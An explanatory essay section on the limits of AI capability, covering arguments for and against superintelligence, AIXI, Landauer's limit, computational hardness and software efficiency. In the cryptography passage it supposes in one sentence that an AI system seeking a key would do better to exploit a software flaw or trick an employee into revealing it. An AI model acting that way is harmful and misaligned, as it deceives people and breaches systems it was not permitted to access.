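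Elsewhere Walsh appeals to Copernicus and Darwin, who taught people that they are less special than they think. He uses this lesson against the idea that AI will take off once it passes the human level, but it counts just as much against the idea that AI will stop there. His objection still stands in a weaker form, because the coincidence argument can't exclude a ceiling modestly above the best people.

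The argument also barely applies to ceilings that people cause. A ceiling near the human level would not be a coincidence if AI levels off because it learned from human writing, or because regulators cap its abilities relative to ours.

Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes "no human ceiling", meaning that AI's abilities will keep improving after they match those of the most capable people. This is a planning assumption, which a cautious company might make even if it thought a ceiling fairly likely. If the company planned for a ceiling and was wrong, its safety methods could fail when it needed them most.

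### Speed, memory and copying

Even if AI never became better than a person at any single judgement, it could still have large practical advantages. Genewein and colleagues list six that grow as computers improve:

- **Input and output:** today's language models can already take in several books in seconds.
- **Processing speed:** more computing power can make a system think faster or follow more lines of thought at once.
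- **Memory:** a system can hold far more in working memory than a person can, and can memorise large parts of the internet.
- **Moving between machines:** a system can transfer to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps even while running.
- **Copying:** a copy can include everything the original has learned, and its owner can pause it and start it again later.
- **Sharing experience:** copies of the same system can exchange records of what they did, or even combine the changes that training makes to each of them.

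The last two matter most for cognitive work. A company that needs 1,000 more tax specialists has to find people who have spent years training. If it has one AI tax specialist, it needs only enough chips to run 1,000 copies. When one copy learns how a new rule works, the company can update the rest, whereas human specialists each have to study the rule.

Genewein and colleagues note that watching another system's experience isn't always enough to learn how to make decisions, because the observer can't test what its own actions would have caused. They also cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who suggests that people form deep, general ideas because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine without that limit may have less need to form them. Training on human writing passes on many of our concepts, but it isn't clear whether this solves the problem.

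Walsh objects that speed doesn't bring intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is a good argument against expecting faster chips alone to produce human-level AI. It is weaker once AI has reached that level, because the AI would then be like an accountant who thinks 100 times faster and already has the skills to do the work. Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as separate, but argues that a large gain in speed with a small gain in intelligence could have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

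### What many human-level copies could do

Genewein and colleagues think that running millions or billions of fast human-level systems would come very close to superintelligence, even if each stayed at the human level. Their definition of superintelligence, which compares AI with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, shows why. In that time, 30,000 experts would do 300,000 years of work. A million AI copies, each working ten times as fast as a person for all 168 hours of the week, would do as much in less than three days.

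Counting hours this way assumes that the copies can divide the work perfectly. Suppose one of the ten years consists of steps that each depend on the one before. Adding copies can't shorten that year, but running them faster can. At the same speed and hours as before, that year's work would take about nine days. If the steps include an experiment that lasts six months, though, the project takes at least six months however many copies there are and however fast they think.

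Communication takes time as well. If a million copies each sent every other copy a message that took one second to read, each copy would spend more than 11 days reading. Human organisations avoid this by having managers pass on summaries, which lose information at every level. Genewein and colleagues expect AI organisations to need fewer levels, because an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every worker. But they also expect coordination to take more effort as a group grows.

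A bigger problem may be that AI agents are too similar. Human groups do well partly because their members specialise and know different things. Today's AI agents often differ only in their instructions, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical systems gains beyond dividing up the work. If every copy misunderstands a tax rule in the same way, a million copies will give the same wrong answer. A few faulty agents could also mislead the others.

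The advantage of copies depends on the task. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, and a computer can check the result, a million independent attempts will almost certainly find one. OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem are an early example of using AI in large numbers. In choosing a company's strategy, the copies could research many more options than any board of directors, but nobody could check quickly which copy was right. Carlsmith similarly argues that human organisations far exceed individuals mainly on work they can divide, and are otherwise limited by their members' abilities.

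Christiano (2026), an AI safety researcher and member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, warns in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that there could soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and are better than the best of them at almost everything. The argument from copies would hold even if individual systems levelled off at the human level.

### Whether "more intelligent" means anything

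Some sceptics doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, AI Futures' reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says they treat superintelligence as "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". The objections that it is meaningless and that it is impossible need different answers.

The writer Kevin Kelly gave a well-known version of the first claim in his 2017 *Wired* essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that intelligence isn't one quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody calls squirrels smarter than people. In Kelly's view, there are many kinds of thinking, and engineers have to give up some of one to get more of another. AI would then produce many new kinds of mind, each with its own strengths, but none would be more capable than us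 in general.

This objection applies especially to claims about the size of the gap. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a November 2026 warning by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, about a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Without a scale, nobody could tell whether a system was 1,000 times smarter than humans or only 100 times.

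But one thing can be better than another without a single scale for comparing them. Carlsmith points out that many different qualities make a house good to live in, yet a mansion can still be better than a shack. Similarly, an AI would be more capable than top experts if it beat them at virtually every cognitive task, which is how the AI Futures Project defines TED-AI. Someone could test whether a system meets that definition one task at a time, without giving it an intelligence score.

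On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky agree with Kelly that intelligence isn't a simple quantity and that more computing power won't always increase it. They reply that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet people are far ahead of chimpanzees. In their view, a similar gap could open between AI and people, even if AI had weaknesses of its own.

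Fixed resources force trade-offs between different kinds of thinking, but with more resources a mind can improve at all of them. The skull limits the size of a human brain, whereas an AI developer can add chips or send different questions to different specialised systems.

Chalmers offers a version of his argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It requires one ability that improves itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build still better programmers. Gains in that ability must also lead to gains in others. If programming improves enormously but scientific judgement barely changes, the explosion is mostly limited to programming. Chalmers considers it an open question how closely different abilities are linked.

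This part of Kelly's objection still holds. AI's abilities are already very uneven, and skills that go together in people may not go together in machines.

### Whether intelligence depends on body and culture

One weakness of the comparison with chimpanzees is that much of people's power comes from knowledge that earlier generations built up, and from the tools and organisations that go with it. Carlsmith notes that a single person without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

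The AI researcher François Chollet argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence only works as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long on the sea floor. Most people with extremely high IQs don't achieve anything extraordinary, because their circumstances also limit them. On this view, something else would soon limit a better artificial brain. Chollet also pointed out that science already improves its own tools, yet in his judgement scientific progress has been roughly steady.

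Part of this objection doesn't apply to language models, because they start from the written record of human culture. They can also use our software, search our libraries and work in our companies. Carlsmith adds that artificial agents could form groups and create technology of their own. Genewein and colleagues think AI culture could eventually develop much faster than ours, because AI systems can share what they learn without putting it into speech or writing.

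But some knowledge is hard to get from text. An experienced manager knows which supplier always delivers late and which client needs a phone call before bad news arrives. An AI system would need access to that experience, or time to gain its own. Chollet's objection is therefore a good reason to expect AI to improve more slowly at work that depends on local knowledge, but little reason to expect a permanent ceiling, since AI can gain experience too, and many copies can gain it at once.

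### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against an intelligence explosion, in which AI would improve its own general intelligence at an accelerating rate and cause a break in human history. He argues that good ideas get harder to find. For example, keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement in what computers can do.

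Walsh quotes Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that the more scientists understand about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. Allen called this the "complexity brake" and thought it would slow the study of human thinking.

Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can matter enormously. Alan Turing was perhaps not many times more intelligent than an average person, but he helped invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing comparable. A 10% gain in ability might therefore lead to a further gain of more than 10%. The example is suggestive, but it leaves out the many people as able as Turing who happened to work on problems that couldn't yet be solved.

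Whether diminishing returns impose a ceiling depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose one generation of AI is 10% more capable than the last and the next is 5% more capable. If the gains keep halving, to 2.5% and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21.4%. If they instead shrink to a third of the first gain, then a quarter, then a fifth, and so on, there is no ceiling, although ability takes about 620 generations to double. The first two gains are the same in both cases, so early evidence of diminishing returns can't show whether a ceiling exists.

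Chess programs' ratings rose only steadily while computing power grew exponentially, yet the programs ended up far above the best human player, so diminishing returns need not mean a low ceiling. Thorstad's evidence counts heavily against an intelligence explosion that sustains itself for long, but much less against AI that slowly becomes far more capable than people. AI could also supply many of the extra researchers that harder problems require, and the self-improvement loop depends largely on whether it can supply enough.

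### Direction, speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams separates these questions in his November 2026 essay *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He describes a group of people who believe that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each belief combines a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go.

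Williams is a sceptic, partly because very strange events rarely happen and this group expects the largest and fastest change in human history within a few years. But he thinks the sceptics' best arguments show, at most, that the group is wrong about speed and scale. AI research might speed up less than the group expects, and superintelligence might be less powerful and more uneven.

The objections in this debate mostly fit his description.

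| Objection | How far above people AI could get | How fast it could get there |
|---|---|---|
| People are already near the highest possible intelligence | Hardly at all | There is nowhere to go |
| Limits may lie just above us (Walsh) | Perhaps only a little | Progress would soon stop |
| Intelligence isn't one quantity (Kelly) | Far ahead in some abilities, perhaps behind in others | Not addressed |
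| Skill at a task isn't skill at improving oneself (Walsh) | No limit implied | More slowly, because people must do more of the work |
| Intelligence depends on culture and environment (Chollet) | No limit for AI that has access to both | More slowly, because experience takes time |
| Returns diminish (Thorstad) | Limited only if the gains shrink quickly enough | Without lasting acceleration |

Only the first objection clearly rules out AI well above the human level, and hardly anyone defends it. Walsh's point about nearby limits doesn't settle whether such AI is possible.

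Williams also thinks the forecasting record favours the people he disagrees with. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did in July 2025. One such surprise is stronger evidence of how fast AI is improving at mathematics than of the highest level it can reach, but it is a reason to be wary of arguments that rely mainly on how strange a claim sounds.

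A person's view of an intelligence explosion also doesn't determine when they expect human-level AI. Chalmers, who defended the argument for an explosion, wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Walsh, who argued against a runaway explosion, wrote in 2016 that superhuman AI was just 30 or 40 years away. That puts it between 2046 and 2056, earlier than the 2061 date for HLMI in that year's AI Impacts survey. Good, who started the debate, had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

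## Limits set by physics and computation

AI's abilities must have a ceiling, because a computer of a given size can hold only a finite number of programs. On any measure of ability, at least one of those programs is the best, and no research could improve on it. But a ceiling matters to a forecast only if it is close to the level AI has reached.

### A formula for intelligence

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a measure called universal intelligence:

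Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, any system that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. μ is an environment, such as a game or a job, together with a rule for giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and Υ is the agent's score.

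The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Playing one complicated game extremely well therefore adds almost nothing to the score.

Hutter's hypothetical agent AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, and each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves its starting weight. After each observation, AIXI gives less weight to hypotheses that fit badly, then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Suppose it has seen the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. One program that fits alternates forever, and another prints the same six digits and then only zeros. If the second program is five bits longer, it gets 1/32 of the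 first one's weight, so AIXI treats 1 as much more likely to come next.

No agent can beat AIXI's score, because AIXI maximises the weighted average that the formula measures. Another agent can still outscore it in a single environment. For example, a chess program that already knows the rules would beat an AIXI that had to work them out.

Even an ideal learner needs evidence. One such learner predicts a fixed sequence of 0s and 1s by a weighted vote among all the programs that fit the sequence so far. Each time the vote is wrong, programs that together hold at least half the remaining weight drop out. The true program, which takes K bits to write down, starts with a weight of 2^(−K) and never drops out, so the learner can make at most K mistakes. For a rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down, the limit is 1,000 mistakes. Genewein and colleagues note that this general approach learns from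 data more efficiently than any other, averaged over all computable environments.

### Why nobody can build AIXI

To test a program as a hypothesis, AIXI must determine whether the program will ever produce its next output. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will eventually stop. If a program H could always do this, someone could write a second program that runs H on its own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong.

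According to Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, no machine, however intelligent, will almost certainly ever break the laws of physics or compute something that no Turing machine, Turing's simple model of a computer, can compute. The second limit rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical process can. Nobody can prove this, but the evidence for it is good. Quantum computers don't contradict it, since they only make some calculations faster.

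AIXI shows that the scale has a top, but not where people or today's AI systems fall on it, because nobody can calculate their scores. The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. An average over all computable worlds may also be a poor guide to usefulness in ours.

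Programs can approximate AIXI and get closer with more computing power, but brute-force approximations improve extremely slowly. If a program tests every hypothesis up to a certain length, each extra bit of length doubles the work, so ten times as much computing power adds only about three bits.

A language model that predicts varied text well is doing a rough version of AIXI's prediction step, and developers can add planning. Genewein and colleagues think this gives some theoretical reason to expect that today's methods could reach superintelligence without hitting a fundamental barrier, but they call the argument incomplete and say that basic shortcomings may still appear.

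### The energy cost of computing

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

energy = k × T × ln 2

Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero, this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at that minimum.

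In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match what the brain does, with 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as a plausible range. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it uses 700 watts, far more than the brain.

| System | Operations per second | Energy per operation (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip, 700 watts | 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
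| Human brain, 20 watts (central estimate) | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Landauer's limit, 20 watts, 1,000 erased bits per operation | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Landauer's limit, 20 watts, one erased bit per operation | 7 × 10²¹ | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |

On these figures, the brain is about 35 times as efficient as the chip. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, which is a guess, the brain uses about 7,000 times the minimum energy that physics allows, and the chip about 240,000 times. If the work chips do per watt grew 1.4-fold each year, they would match the brain's efficiency in about 11 years and reach the physical limit in about 37.

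The comparison is loose for several reasons. The brain doesn't multiply numbers as a chip does, so Carlsmith estimated how many operations would reproduce the useful part of its activity, and the top of his range is 10,000 times the bottom. Chips rarely run at their top speed, and the 700 watts doesn't include cooling. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information. In principle, a computer could avoid most erasures by running its calculations reversibly, though no one has built a practical reversible computer.

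Energy per operation doesn't limit the size of a machine, so the laws of physics don't stop one from doing far more computation than a person. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. If all that power went to H100s, with none for cooling, the data centre could do as many operations a second as 1.4 million brains. Its software would determine what it could achieve with that computation.

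Other physical limits are even more remote. Bremermann's limit on how fast matter can process information is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. The Bekenstein bound on how much information a region can contain is about 10⁴² bits for something with the size and mass of a brain.

### How large a fast mind can be

Light covers 450 kilometres in the time a nerve signal takes to cross the brain. Suppose a machine thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person and its parts need to exchange signals as often per thought as parts of the brain do. Its parts can then be at most 450 metres apart. If it thinks a million times as fast, the limit is 45 centimetres.

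A mind that small would be hard to cool. At 10¹⁵ operations for each second of human thought, a millionfold speed-up takes a million H100s and 700 megawatts, which could not fit into 45 centimetres. Chips close to Landauer's limit (with 1,000 erasures per operation) would need only about three kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle. A thousandfold speed-up needs 1,000 H100s, which fit in one building. Connecting more chips would not necessarily make a language model think 1,000 times as fast, because each word depends on the words before it and moving data in and out of memory takes time.

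A very large mind would have to do much of its thinking locally. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth through optical fibre, nearly 70 times as long as a nerve signal takes to cross a brain. Parts of a planet-sized system would therefore work more like colleagues in different offices, although they could exchange whole libraries of text several times a minute.

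### Problems that more computing power barely helps with

Many planning and design problems amount to setting a group of on-off switches so that they satisfy a list of rules. In the version called 3-SAT, each rule involves at most three switches. With n switches there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each added switch doubles the work of a brute-force search, which tries them all. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would be ten billion times larger after ten years. Ten billion is about 2³³, so a brute-force search could then handle only about 33 more switches.

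A better algorithm can speed up a computation far more than faster chips can. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 whose running time grows as 1.618ⁿ, where n is the number of switches. For 100 switches, it takes more than a billion times fewer steps than brute force, ignoring how long each step takes. But its running time still grows exponentially, so ten billion times as much computing power would let it handle only about 48 more switches in the same time.

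The exponential time hypothesis holds that the running time of any algorithm for 3-SAT grows exponentially in the worst case. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. Cook quotes a simplified version of OpenAI's result, in which the running time grows roughly as 2^(εn), where ε can be as small as anyone likes. If ε is 0.1, ten billion times as much computing power adds about 330 switches instead of 33. However, the constants in the running time depend on ε and can be so large that the method is useless for any problem people actually have.

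Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a Lean check confirmed a slightly lower speed than OpenAI's paper claims, but one that still refutes the exponential time hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* also says the practical effect is very limited for now, because the new method needs so much computing power.

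The proofs don't settle the most famous question in the field, P versus NP, which is whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Here "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. According to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), most researchers suspect that many of these problems are hard to solve. If they are right, no machine could solve large enough versions of some problems in a practical amount of time.

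The autumn's events are still a warning against treating an unproven limit as a fact about what AI can't do. Hundreds of papers had assumed that the exponential time hypothesis was true.

### How approximation and structure help

The worst case is often avoidable. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible tours has about 99,000 digits, so no computer could try them all. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was within 0.01% of the best. Proving that his tour was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years' work by one computer.

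The March 2003 route would have been good enough for a delivery company. Real maps also have structure that lets a program ignore nearly all the alternatives, because a good tour mostly connects places that are close together. Much of what looks like intelligence consists of finding such structure, so worst-case hardness may limit a superintelligence's ability to find exact answers much more than it limits its usefulness.

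Walsh argues that even a superhuman intelligence won't be able to find good approximate solutions to some kinds of problems. In 3-SAT, if every rule involves exactly three different switches, setting the switches at random breaks each rule with a probability of 1/8, so it satisfies 87.5% of the rules on average. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher share, even when it's possible to satisfy every rule.

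Cryptographers look for problems with no structure that an attacker could exploit. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and ten billion times as much computing power helps someone guessing the key only as much as knowing 33 of its bits. An AI system would do better to look for a flaw in the software or trick an employee into revealing the key.

These problems are at least as hard for people, but a system with a million times our computing power would do only slightly better than us on some of them.

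### How much better AI software could get

Developers can improve how AI uses computing power before it reaches any limit on that power. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) counts training algorithms, post-training improvements and better use of computing power at run time as software. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods.

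In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that once AI has automated AI research, software could become more efficient by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches effective limits. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, that would take about 13 to 34 years. A self-improvement loop could reach those limits much sooner, although r, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, would have to fall as software approached them.

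Human learning gives a benchmark for such estimates. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. If the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, a training method as efficient as human learning would need 10,000 times less computation, or four factors of ten. The rest of the range depends on how far a machine could improve on human learning. Some improvement seems likely, since a future accountant spends most of those 30 years on things unrelated to accounting.

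The weakest part of the estimate is how much more efficient than human learning an AI could be, because no such system exists yet. The human benchmark is also uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction, and it leaves out evolution, which gave the brain a useful structure before it learned anything. An AI developer may have to spend computation on an equivalent search for structure.

Greater efficiency also doesn't guarantee a matching gain in ability. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, even a 10^16-fold gain in efficiency only cuts the reducible prediction error to about a sixth of its original value. Nobody knows what a system with an error that low could do.

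One part of AI software may already have a known limit on its efficiency. Training and running neural networks consist largely of multiplying matrices, large tables of numbers. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI announced a method whose work grows as the 2.25th power of the table's width, and a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. The schoolbook method's work grows as the third power. For tables 10,000 numbers wide, the third power is 1,000 times the 2.25th, though the new method's overheads could cancel the gain on real chips. If the proof is right, researchers can stop looking for a lower exponent, but they can still design models that need fewer multiplications.

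### The case for an early ceiling

Some people expect physical limits to stop AI soon after it reaches the human level, perhaps within a factor of ten. They argue that AI improved because chips did, and that chips can't shrink much further. In 2015, for example, Intel's chief executive said that new generations of chips were taking two and a half years to arrive, up from two.

Better chips account for only part of AI's progress. Effective compute grows roughly 11-fold a year, and hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, or about a sixth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If chips stopped improving, higher spending and better algorithms would still increase effective compute 7.5-fold a year for as long as those trends continued.

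The claim about chips is more plausible as a claim about engineering than about physics. Manufacturers may well find that smaller transistors leak too much current or cost too much to make. But the H100 uses hundreds of thousands of times the minimum energy under the assumptions above, and the brain shows that matter at body temperature can compute with much less energy than the H100 does. Any limit that takes effect soon would therefore be a limit of current silicon chips.

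The argument is least convincing when it infers a ceiling near the human level from slower progress in chips. As with any shortage of inputs, AI would level off at whatever ability more money and better algorithms could still achieve. Genewein and colleagues accept that current methods may reach their natural limits by the end of the decade, but they don't expect those limits to fall at any particular level of ability.

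### What superintelligence could not do

Besides the limits of physics, logic and computation, Genewein and colleagues list several practical ones, including the slow experiments and imprecise measurements that already hold back medicine and weather forecasting. Superintelligent AI also couldn't arrange matter in every way it could imagine, and building things would still take time, energy and materials.

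Genewein and colleagues stress that such a list can't show whether AI could achieve a particular goal, such as simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate.
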